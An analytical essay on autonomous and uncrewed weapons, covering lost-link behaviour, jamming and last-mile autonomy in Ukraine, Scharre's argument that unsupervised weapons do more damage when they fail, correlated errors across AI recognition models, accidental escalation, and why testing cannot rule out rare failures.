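General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the person steering the weapon was concentrating on one point of the bridge, on a screen about five inches across, and saw movement less than a second before impact. Ekkehard Wenz, a German critic who analysed NATO's video, argued that the crew had much longer and aimed at the train on purpose. The committee found deliberate targeting unlikely because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge. It added that even by Wenz's estimate, the person steering probably had less than seven or eight seconds. The crew who spared the church needed nine, so even a careful crew might have failed to avoid the train at Grdelica, although a moving train may be easier to recognise than a church.

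This defence does not cover the second bomb, because nobody had to decide within seconds whether to launch it. The controller had seen the first bomb hit the train, but the bridge was still standing, so the crew circled back and launched another at the far end of the bridge. Smoke and cloud hid the target, the train had slid forward, and the second bomb hit part of it as well. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless, but all agreed that the prosecutor should not open an investigation.

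Decisions can take much longer when the supervisor doesn't know what has gone wrong. Pietrucha cites the loss of an American Predator drone in Afghanistan in October 2012. Its crew, on the other side of the world, got a warning that part of the propeller mechanism was overheating. While the pilot tried to fix this, the propeller jammed in reverse. The pilot could not save the Predator, but deliberately crashed it on empty ground. Investigators blamed a mechanical fault and needless movements of the control lever, but they also found that the checklist and the simulator training were wrong. Pietrucha points out that an autonomous aircraft would have carried the same bad checklist in its software.

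### When the link goes dead

The usual choices for a weapon's lost-link behaviour are to return, circle, continue or self-destruct, and each has its own danger:

- **Return.** The weapon has to find its own way back, and the jamming that cut the link may have disrupted its navigation too. It may also arrive with a live warhead among the people who launched it.
- **Circle.** The link may come back. If it doesn't, the weapon runs out of fuel and falls on whatever is below.
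- **Continue.** The weapon finishes its last assignment even if the reason for the attack has disappeared.
- **Self-destruct.** Debris lands on people underneath, and an enemy can destroy the weapons just by jamming them. Falling debris is a real danger. In November 2026 drone debris killed two people in Russia's Smolensk region, according to the local governor, whom Cyprus Mail's *NATO jets scrambled as drone alerts sweep Baltic states* (2026) cites through Russian news agencies.

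Scharre classifies uncrewed vehicles by what they may shoot at while out of contact. One that "fails safe" may strike only targets that people approved beforehand, and may not use lethal force to protect itself. One that "fails dangerous" may also shoot back in self-defence, within limits, and one that "fails deadly" may attack any new targets it finds. Even a fail-safe weapon completes an approved strike without contact, so one given the Minab coordinates would still have hit the school after losing its link. Military rules restrict some of these choices, but the chosen behaviour also has to work when the link fails.

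In two American cases from 1956, people lost control of an aircraft and had no reliable fallback. In one of them, on 16 August, the Navy launched a Hellcat from Point Mugu in California. The Hellcat was a wartime fighter converted to fly by radio as a target for missile tests. It stopped responding, probably because either the transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft had failed, and headed for Los Angeles. Two jets fired 208 rockets at it and missed every time, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* recounts. The rockets set off brush fires, some of them close to a munitions plant. Fragments tore through two homes in Palmdale, and one rocket hit the road in front of a car carrying a man and his mother, who were unhurt. The Hellcat then ran out of fuel, cut through some power lines and crashed in the desert. Apart from the cut power lines, all the damage came from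 the attempt to stop the drone.

The Snark that the Air Force launched from Cape Canaveral on 5 December had a destruct system. It was supposed to fly to the area around Puerto Rico and come back, but it drifted eight miles off its path for every hundred it flew. Crews at a string of island stations sent steering commands and then destruct commands, but none worked. Fighters took off from Puerto Rico too late to catch it. Radar last showed it off Venezuela, heading for the Amazon jungle, and where it came down is still uncertain. The destruct system could switch to its emergency battery only while the main power supply still worked, and the Air Force's analysis found that the missile's voltage had dropped too low for the switch. Later Snarks had a second power line.

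These failures continued as electronics improved. On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. It should then have returned to base, according to FlightGlobal, or circled, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010). Instead it flew 23 miles into restricted airspace around the capital. The Navy said it came within about 40 miles of Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The Navy blamed a software fault.

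The operators regained control of the helicopter by switching to another ground control station, so it could evidently still receive orders. This took about 30 minutes, according to a New York Times report summarised by IEEE Spectrum. The helicopter was unarmed, but half an hour would be a very long time for an armed one to be out of control. Sometimes a drone that stops responding can only be stopped by force. The Air Force had to bring down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan in September 2009, according to Engadget.

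### Jamming, cables and the last few hundred metres

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, Hindustan Times reported in October 2026. Lost-link behaviour was designed for rare emergencies, but there it may determine how an ordinary attack ends.

Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. Jammers have no effect on the cable, so the operator can still see the drone's video and break off an attack, but only as far as the cable reaches. In 2025 Russian forces also began to use mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. They relied more heavily on mesh networks after SpaceX cut off their unauthorised terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, in February 2026.

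Ukraine has put more effort into last-mile autonomy, which keeps an attack going even if jamming cuts the link. According to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, drones with this software fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes such software that developers can fit to many types of drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells an add-on module from $150 and says it raises hit rates two to five times.

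AI targeting software seems to have improved quickly. In September 2025 a Ukrainian drone pilot called Bohdan, whose unit had tried it, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that the software was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. He expected fibre-optic drones to spread instead. A year later Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, described a trial in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed.

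Passing required only two hits in at most three attempts, so a system that hits half the time would pass half the time. The trial tested whether drones hit the right vehicle on a test range, but not whether a pilot could still call them off.

The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but gives no starting figure. On 2 September a defence source told the defence publication Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance. The Hornet costs about $5,000 and can fly up to 200 kilometres. Soldiers of Ukraine's Azov Corps added Starlink to it, which extended its range and made it harder to jam, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026). A drone can therefore have both a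 link and software that works without one. Ukraine's ministry says the software in its mid-range drones takes over only during the approach, Euromaidan Press (2026) reported.

Last-mile autonomy is in effect a lost-link behaviour of the "continue" kind. A drone that locks on from 500 metres at 40 metres per second would hit 12.5 seconds later, as in the earlier example. If the link works and the design allows it, the pilot might still break off the attack in that time. If jammers have cut the link, the pilot's last chance to do so was before the lock. Unlike in Zaporizhzhia, a person chose the target, but anyone who walks up to the vehicle in those final seconds is as exposed as the people at the petrol station were.

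Removing the control link also doesn't stop jamming from disrupting satellite navigation. On 23 March 2026 a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania, and two days later others came down in Latvia and hit the chimney of a power plant in Estonia. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) blames Russian electronic warfare, probably during attacks on Russian oil terminals. In May another drone crashed near an oil storage site in the Latvian city of Rezekne. The dispute over Latvia's handling of stray drones brought down its coalition government, DW reported.

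Ukrainian officials say Russia deliberately steers Ukraine's drones into NATO countries, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026) reports that Estonia's government asked Kyiv to control them better. Ukraine apologised after the crashes in Finland and Latvia, and had strong reason to stop its drones from hitting its allies, so its crews probably could not reach the drones or did not know they were off course.

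That leaves neighbouring countries to stop the drones. On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. On the night before 11 November, jets tried and failed to shoot down an unidentified drone over Lithuania, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). Debris from a NATO missile was later found on the ground, so, as at Palmdale seventy years earlier, the weapons meant to stop a runaway drone put people below in some danger.

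### What a link costs

Operators who transmit can give away their position, and Hindustan Times lists concealment among the advantages of a drone with no control link. Operators may also depend on a company that can switch the service off, as SpaceX did to the Russian terminals. An enemy who breaks into the channel may be able to send their own orders.

Some people might cut the link for fear of hacking. Scharre calls this "a strange choice". Malicious software can still get into a weapon by other routes, such as during maintenance, and without the link nobody can retake control. In his view, a weapon without a link might be somewhat less likely to fall into an enemy's hands, but the results could be far worse if it did. His argument is a good answer to fears of hacking but a weaker one to jamming, because a front-line pilot may lose the link even if the designers wanted to keep it.

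Scharre argues that jamming need not cut off communications completely. Capable militaries can use jam-resistant links, although these carry less data over shorter distances, and someone in a nearby vehicle could then approve the attacks. The limit on data is less of a problem for an order to abort, which can be very short, than for live video.

A weapon could therefore transmit nothing and still receive an order to abort. It would send back no images, so nobody could spot a church at the last moment, but commanders could act on news from elsewhere, such as a ceasefire or a report that families had moved into the building. If an enemy jammed the signal, the weapon would be no harder to stop than one with no receiver. If an enemy forged the order, the attack would fail, but this would not endanger bystanders as long as the weapon had somewhere harmless to come down. Operators would transmit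 only to call off an attack, so they would rarely reveal their location. The AI version of Russia's Molniya drone cannot receive an abort order.

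## Why a fault does more damage when nobody can step in

Losing the power to recall a weapon matters only if the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong thing. Scharre starts from there, and assumes an autonomous weapon that works properly and lawfully under most conditions. He allows that it may go wrong less often than a weapon under human control, but he worries about how far the damage spreads when it does.

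### The argument step by step

His argument rests on five premises:

1. Any complex weapon will sooner or later attack something its operators did not mean to attack.
2. A weapon that selects its own targets can go on making the same mistake until someone corrects it or it runs out of ammunition.
3. A person who approves or watches the attacks can usually stop them sooner.
4. Copies of a weapon run the same software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.
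5. People differ, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

Scharre compares two versions of the same weapon, a semi-autonomous one with a person who can step in and an autonomous one without. He concludes that the autonomous version can do more damage when it fails, even if it fails less often. Evidence that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers therefore doesn't refute this conclusion, though it may change which weapon a military should choose.

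The damage a failing weapon can do depends partly on the hazard of its task, meaning the size of the warhead, the kind of target and the surroundings. A weapon that hunts people endangers civilians more than one that hunts radars. The damage also depends on how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Scharre contrasts a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs between continents with a small quadcopter carrying a pistol. Both could be fully autonomous, but the bomber would be more worrying.

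A malfunctioning weapon can cause trouble without firing. Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands. Friendly forces would have to keep clear of anywhere it might fly.

### Four weapons that hunt radars

To isolate the effect of human control, Scharre compares four weapons, imagining that all of them find enemy radars with the same sensor and software. Two are real, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition. The other two are hypothetical drones that can fire several missiles and return. He then asks what would happen if the shared software began to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

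| Weapon | How long it can search | Most wrong targets one weapon can hit | What people can do after the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About four and a half minutes of flight | One | Fire no more of them |
| Harpy loitering munition | More than two and a half hours | One | Launch no more, though they may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Semi-autonomous drone | Hours | One per mistaken approval | Refuse the next request |
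| Fully autonomous drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | One for each missile it carries | Nothing until it lands or runs out |

A faulty HARM can hit the wrong object only if that object is in view during the short time the missile's sensor is on. A faulty Harpy searches for more than thirty times as long, over a much wider area, so it is more likely to find a wrong target. The longer flight also means that more Harpies may already be in the air, beyond recall, when somebody notices the problem. Scharre says the longer, wider search gives the Harpy greater damage potential, but by his own definition that is only partly right, because one Harpy can hit one wrong target, just like one HARM.

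The semi-autonomous drone would circle like a Harpy, but when it found a radar it would send the details to a person, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings. It would fire a missile, much like the HARM, only if the person approved. Even if its software were as faulty as the Harpy's, the person could refuse the target, or approve one bad strike, see the result and refuse the rest. With the same fault, the fully autonomous version would keep firing until it had no missiles left, possibly over thousands of miles.

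A HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar stands next to a block of flats, but someone launching a Harpy can only judge whether it is acceptable to destroy radars in that area in general. If one of those radars is next to a block of flats, the attack can be wrong even though the software worked perfectly, as with the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia.

### Counting the wrong attacks

Scharre makes his case in words. The formula below is not his, and the numbers that go with it are invented, but together they show how the factors combine:

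*Wrong attacks per weapon = the smaller of (ammunition) and (attack rate × time to correction)*

Suppose 50 autonomous drones each carry four missiles and fire one every ten minutes, and a fault makes every attack a wrong one. If controllers stop the drones after 15 minutes, the fleet has made 75 wrong attacks, an average of one and a half per drone. If nobody can stop them, every drone fires all four missiles and the fleet makes 200 wrong attacks.

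The deadline for a correction is the ammunition divided by the attack rate, which here is 40 minutes. An order that arrives later prevents nothing. If the same drones attacked sixty times an hour, they would run out of ammunition in four minutes, and a supervisor who needed 15 minutes to step in would be too late to prevent any attacks. Supervision is therefore most useful when a weapon attacks slowly or carries a lot of ammunition. Making a weapon faster without making its supervisor faster gives up some of that protection, even if the off switch stays in place.

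The time to correction runs until someone who can stop the weapon does so, which can take much longer than noticing the fault. In June 2025 the US military was testing drone boats off California when one of them suddenly switched into autonomous mode while a crewed boat was towing it. Its software was set to keep it 80 metres from every other object, so it tried to get away from the boat it was tied to. The captain of the towboat saw at once that something was wrong but had no way to take control. The drone capsized the towboat, threw the captain into the water and then turned back towards him. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man out.

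The journalist Katrina Manson describes the incident in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage that Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces. The incident lasted three minutes, in which time the 50 imaginary drones would make about 15 wrong attacks. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent the command that released the safety lock, so the remote link caused this fault. Engineers then added a physical button to the boats to block such commands.

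### When every copy fails together

The jump from four wrong attacks to 200 comes entirely from assuming that all 50 drones have the same fault at the same time. Something similar has already happened. Scharre recounts that when eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. A worn part would probably have failed in only one aircraft, but all eight were running the same software when they crossed the line.

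In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the American arms company Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), reports that the boats rejected their inputs and idled, and that sailors spent the night towing them to shore. The drifting boats were a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, but a fleet that stops after a fault does far less damage than one that keeps going. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, although four sailors gave unusually blunt warnings in its follow-up report.

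The equipment that lets people supervise a fleet can also fail for every weapon at once. Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, citing Reuters, reports that a worldwide Starlink outage in 2025 left about two dozen drone boats drifting off California for nearly an hour. If armed boats were set to keep selecting targets after losing contact, such an outage would leave the whole fleet unsupervised within seconds. The boats would attack the wrong things only if their targeting software also failed, but an enemy could cause both failures at once by jamming the link and putting out decoys.

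Software that learns to recognise targets has faults that are less clear-cut than a date-line error, but copies of the software share those too. In one test of this, *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave six AI models puzzles that required following paths through an image and answering with a sequence of colours. Each model attempted the same images three times and largely failed on the same ones. When two of a model's attempts at an image both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model, although very many wrong sequences were possible. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) found that misreadings also recurred on the same items in a different visual task, strongly in one family of models and less clearly in another.

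These are general-purpose models, and drones over different streets never see exactly the same picture. A flaw in recognising one odd-looking water tank will spoil one attack. To spoil 200, the flaw needs a trigger that most of the fleet meets, such as snow, a new style of camouflage or a decoy that the enemy has deployed in large numbers. So 200 is the maximum, and many shared faults would spoil far fewer attacks.

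A military could mix weapons from several suppliers, which should make it somewhat less likely that one trigger would affect all of them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that the more alike a group of image classifiers was, the fewer different inputs it took to fool most of them. But different makers' products are more alike than buyers might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on errors more often.

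### The average and the worst case

A weapon with a fault that affects every attack can be safer on average than one supervised by people, yet do much more damage when the fault occurs. Suppose an operation involves 200 attacks. If people approve each one and err 2 percent of the time, independently, they will make about four wrong attacks. Suppose instead that a machine has a 0.5 percent chance of a fault that makes all 200 attacks wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. It averages one wrong attack per operation, but each operation has either none or 200.

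| Who controls the 200 attacks | Average wrong attacks | Usual result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve each attack | 4 | Between 1 and 8 | More than 10, in fewer than 1 operation in 300 |
| A machine that nobody can stop | 1 | None | 200, in 1 operation in 200 |
| The same machine, stopped after 15 minutes | 0.4 | None | 75, in 1 operation in 200 |

The third row assumes that the attacks come from the same 50 drones as before.

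Over 100 operations, the people would make about 400 wrong attacks and the machine that nobody can stop would make about 100 on average. The machine has a 61 percent chance of making none, and a commander who had seen 100 flawless operations would find it hard to believe the fault existed. It has a 39 percent chance of at least one operation in which every target it hits is wrong.

If the numbers are right and each wrong attack does the same harm, anyone who cares only about the total number of victims should prefer the unstoppable machine to the people. That is a serious argument, and Scharre's five premises don't refute it, but it has two weaknesses. First, wrong attacks can do more harm when they happen together. An army can absorb four fratricides spread over a campaign, while 200 in one afternoon might make it lose the battle. Second, the comparison depends on the 0.5 percent figure.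 If the real chance of the fault were 2 percent, the machine would average four wrong attacks, the same as the people, and it would also cause the catastrophes. Distinguishing a 0.5 percent chance from a 2 percent chance takes a great many realistic trials, and it may be impossible to run them for rare battlefield faults.

The table's last row has a lower average and a smaller worst case than the row above it, and the same usual result. This supports Scharre more directly than the comparison with people does, because his claim is about adding a person who can stop the machine. The last row assumes that supervisors notice the fault and rarely halt attacks they should have allowed, and both assumptions can fail.

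### People make the same mistakes too

The figure for human error was based on the assumption that people make mistakes independently. Scharre relies on this when he calls human mistakes "idiosyncratic", but it's the weakest of his premises, because people who use the same information can make the same mistake. Everyone who approved the strike on the school in Minab was working, directly or indirectly, from a record that was years out of date. If the same database had supplied 200 targets, 200 careful people could each have approved a bad strike. The crew who spared the church in Serbia had their own current source of information, the weapon's camera.

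People also make the same mistakes when nobody has misinformed them. In an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, programmers separately wrote programs to do the same job, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes "in the same hard places".

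Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested the same thing with pictures. They compared people and image-recognition networks on line drawings, silhouettes and images with misleading textures. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers measured shared errors with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two observers err on the same pictures only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they err on exactly the same ones. People's errors overlapped well beyond chance, and the networks' errors overlapped with one another even more in all three experiments.

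*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) put the average kappa between people at 0.32. If two observers have the same error rate *p*, the chance that one errs on a picture that the other has got wrong is:

*p + kappa × (1 − p)*

If two reviewers each have an error rate of 2 percent and the kappa between their errors is 0.32, the second will be wrong in about 33 percent of the cases the first gets wrong, compared with 2 percent if their errors were independent. The figure for drone video could be quite different, but this result suggests that a second human reviewer looking at the same picture adds less protection than one whose errors were independent.

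Human operators are still less dangerous than copies of one program, because most of their errors will be scattered. Two hundred operators looking at 200 different places will each find different pictures hard to interpret. They tend to make the same mistake when they rely on the same bad source and have no fresh view of the target. A live picture gives them that view, so the case for human supervision is strongest when the operator's information comes from somewhere other than the weapon's own target data.

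A human check is also more useful if people and machines make different mistakes. In two of the three experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the networks' errors overlapped with people's hardly more than chance would predict. Newer models make mistakes more like people's. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 models identify objects from silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Four of the 34 shared people's errors as much as people share one another's, and the rest typically reached 78 percent of that level. As recognition software improves, a supervisor will have fewer mistakes to catch but may be more likely to miss those that remain.

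How correlated errors look in measurements like these depends on what the researcher counts as independent, as Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. For instance, if some pictures are harder than others, observers with nothing else in common will fail on the same ones. The researcher's choice matters for explaining why weapons fail together, but it makes little difference to the people they hit.

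### Single-use weapons and waves

Scharre's most alarming case is a drone with a full load of missiles and nobody in control. Most of the unsupervised weapons now flying over Ukraine can strike only once, so their ammunition in the formula is one. If 50 of them shared a fault, they could make at most 50 wrong attacks, compared with 200 for 50 of the imaginary drones, which carry four missiles each.

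Commanders can reduce the number of wrong attacks further by launching in waves. Scharre notes that operators who can't recall a Harpy can still hold back the next one. If they send ten and check the results before sending ten more, a fault that shows up in the first wave causes no more than ten wrong attacks.

For launching in waves to work, somebody must be able to see what the first wave hit. The later search at Bakhmut showed almost nothing about what each quadcopter had done, so operators would have launched a second wave knowing little more than when they launched the first. The fault must also appear early, and one that depends on nightfall or snow may not. If operators let each wave of Harpies search for its full two and a half hours, five waves would take twelve and a half hours, in which the enemy could switch off its radars or move them. Commanders who want to overwhelm a defence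 can't use waves, because they need all the weapons to arrive together.

Counting wrong attacks leaves out how much harm each one does. The formula would count Minab as two wrong attacks, but they killed more than 150 people. Small ammunition loads or attacking in waves would not have helped much, since the first missile was already aimed at a school.

The formula also ignores the attacks that a supervisor wrongly prevents or delays too long. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, makes this objection using the Phalanx, a close-in gun on American warships. While a crew member takes seconds to approve a shot, the incoming missile gets closer. Scharre accepts this for defence against mass rocket and missile attacks, and he reports that more than 30 countries have bought defensive systems with modes that fire without waiting for approval. His answer, that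 crews stay beside these systems and use them only in narrow circumstances, does not cover a drone alone over enemy territory.

### Starting a fight by accident

A Harpy doesn't come back, so its operators launch it only when they have already decided to use force. They may not know which radar it will hit, but they know they are attacking. But if a drone can return, a government can send it on patrol before any fighting starts. Scharre argues that if that drone is armed and selects its own targets, the government may have handed it the decision to begin hostilities.

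He doubts that states would do this in ordinary peacetime but finds it entirely plausible in a crisis. An uncrewed patrol can go into more dangerous places, react faster than one that has to ask permission, and defend itself if an enemy jams its link. Each is a sensible reason on its own. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters report, describes an American plan for a naval fleet that can move in swarms without human command, partly with the Taiwan Strait in mind.

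The same report describes a Navy test off California in July 2025 in which one drone boat stalled and another hit its side and vaulted over the deck while officials were still trying to fix the software. In a disputed strait, the boat that was hit might belong to a foreign navy. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists misidentified targets and unexpectedly aggressive manoeuvres among the ways such weapons could escalate a conflict. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that troops who don't fully understand how a system can fail may escalate a conflict without meaning to, for example when using autonomous vessels to deceive an opponent.

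A weapon can escalate a crisis even when its software identifies everything correctly. A patrolling drone might correctly recognise that an enemy air-defence radar was tracking it and destroy the radar, a legitimate military target, on a day when its government was trying to avoid a war. The formula would count this as one wrong attack, even if it led to war. A person has to be able to step in before the first shot, because neither a small ammunition load nor a recall order that arrives after launch would prevent it.

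Horowitz, a political scientist, notes that in 2015 Pakistan shot down an Indian drone in the disputed region of Kashmir and Turkey shot down a drone near its border with Syria. Neither shooting led to a war, but no crew died in either, which made it easier for the other side to let the matter go. If an autonomous drone killed the crew of a patrol boat by mistake, the government that deployed it would have to explain that the attack was a malfunction, and its opponent would have good reason not to believe it.

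Two such fleets facing each other would be harder to manage than one. Each might treat the other's automatic response as a new attack and respond in turn, faster than officials on either side could work out what had started it. Scharre calls the possible result a "flash war", by analogy with the sudden stock market crashes that trading programs have helped cause. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt two navies. Each would have to build in its own pause, which Scharre thinks a person approving each attack can provide. The pause is safest if both sides have one, and a navy that suspects its opponent has left it out will be tempted to leave out its own.

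## Why testing cannot rule out rare failures in combat

In the 200-attack example, the case for the machine that no one could stop relied on an assumed chance of a fault. A military would have to estimate the real chance from trials. Trials find common faults quickly but are much worse at showing that rare ones don't exist, especially if the weapon will fight somewhere unlike the test site.

### What "unpredictable" means

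Scharre warns that an autonomous weapon can pass its trials and still fail badly in situations its programmers did not allow for. This is a harder problem than an erratic weapon, which would fail its trials. Critics often call autonomous weapons unpredictable, and in this sense the word means that a weapon works reliably in most conditions but nobody knows which conditions will make it fail.

By this definition, an artillery shell with a known dud rate of 2 percent is predictable, because a commander can plan for the duds without knowing which shells will fail. A landmine is also predictable, because its user knows what will set it off, even without knowing who will. The software in the F-22s that crossed the date line was unpredictable even though it involved no chance. It would presumably have failed on every crossing, but nobody expected the first failure.

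If engineers don't know what triggers a fault, they can't work out how often the trigger will occur, so they often can't estimate the accident rate in advance.

### Where unknown failures come from

Testing can miss rare failures partly because there are too many combinations of conditions to try. If a weapon's behaviour depended on only 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether the satellite signal is working, there would be more than a billion combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take about 2,000 years. Engineers therefore test a sample and assume that similar conditions will give similar results.

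For a weapon that uses a camera, the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Benchmarks* that testing them all is not feasible. Their team at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried an off-the-shelf recognition model on 289 pictures of military vehicles taken from three public videos from Ukraine. It named the type of vehicle correctly in 81 percent of the pictures from one video, 88 percent from another and 45 percent from the third. They had not trained the model for this job and were not trying to build a good one, so the scores are weak evidence of how any weapon in service would perform. But anyone who had tested the model only on the two easier videos would have expected it to be right more than 80 percent of the time.

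In a larger experiment, Shaya (2026) traced part of such a drop to its cause. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* describes a network trained to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8 percent of the time on new images from those settings, but 22.8 percent of the time on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. Guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

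Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on what was left. It still scored 75.6 percent in the familiar settings, so it could often classify an image correctly from the background alone. Relying on the background reduced its accuracy in the new settings. When the network was given only the vehicle, its accuracy there rose to 30.8 percent, which is still poor, so the background explains only part of the failure.

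Accuracy also depended on the radar's viewing angle. In a separate test, it averaged 57 percent when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. A model that other researchers had already trained on about 180,000 radar images scored the same as the first network on the standard tests but relied more on the background, which those tests could not show.

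An arms company would collect images from far more than two settings, so its recogniser should lose less accuracy in a new setting. The experiment is still a warning about test scores, because 96.8 percent looked excellent but did not indicate how well the recogniser would work in a city.

Recognition software trained on examples is also harder to inspect than older software. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, contrasts it with air-defence systems such as the Patriot, whose engineers wrote explicit rules and can trace why an input led to an output. A trained network's rules emerge from its data instead. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that users who don't know what mistakes such a weapon could make may be unable to set sensible limits on where it goes. Written rules don't prevent every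 mistake either, since the Patriot had them and still shot down friendly aircraft.

One possible remedy is a weapon that detects unfamiliar conditions and holds its fire. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews the kinds of change that such a monitor would have to catch. Some would be visible in the sensor data, such as weather that the training images never showed. But in what the paper calls "concept shift", the input looks the same and the correct label has changed. For example, a model of truck that carried troops last week may be evacuating families this week, and the software cannot detect that change from the truck's shape.

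Networks may also fail to detect gaps in their training data. Shaya trained one on images that showed most vehicle types from the test angle but left out a few. It classified most pictures of those few as one of the covered types, and its accuracy on them fell to 9 percent. When it was trained with no images of any type from that angle, its accuracy on the same vehicles was higher, at about 22 percent.

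### Weapons that go on learning

Most AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them, but some keep updating themselves from the data they collect in service. Homeland Security News Wire points out that approval then loses much of its meaning. A certificate shows that a weapon met certain requirements on a certain date, and once the weapon has changed itself, the trial results describe an earlier version.

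Wood and Rebera add two practical difficulties. If a system can rewrite its own program during a mission, investigators may never be certain which code was running when it went wrong. And even if the software never learns in the field, a manufacturer that retrains it every few weeks may replace a version before reviewers have finished examining it. A military could freeze and test each version before releasing it, but its weapons might then adapt more slowly than an enemy's tactics.

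If a weapon learns in the field, an enemy can use camouflage and deception to distort what it learns as well as what it detects.

### An enemy who looks for the flaw

Everyone who works at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon, Scharre observes, operates among people who want it to go wrong. They may break into its software or feed it false signals. They may also study how it behaves and exploit the patterns they find, which he calls behavioural hacking. His example is a London trader whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with market manipulation that, according to a regulator, had helped cause the sudden stock market crash of May 2010.

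Testing estimates how often a weapon will by chance meet a situation it handles badly, but an enemy can create that situation deliberately. Once the enemy has found a flaw that random trials would hit one time in a million, it can recreate the same situation for every weapon that arrives.

### How many clean trials it takes

Leave the enemy aside for a moment and suppose that engineers can run realistic trials, each independent of the others. If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is:

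*(1 − p)ⁿ*

Setting the probability of *n* tests without a failure equal to 5 percent and solving for the failure rate *p* gives a value very close to 3 divided by *n*. This is the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record, and statisticians call it the 95 percent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a run that clean would occur less than one time in twenty.

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, it probably fails less than once in 100 attempts. Showing that it probably fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. The table lists these numbers alongside a long campaign in which the weapons meet two million objects they should leave alone.

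| Failure rate the trials rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in two million encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2 |

A weapon with 30,000 perfect trials behind it could therefore still attack 200 wrong objects. It might also attack none, since 200 is the highest number consistent with the trial record. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in two million encounters is about 86 percent. The chance of no failures is 0.999999 multiplied by itself two million times, or about 14 percent.

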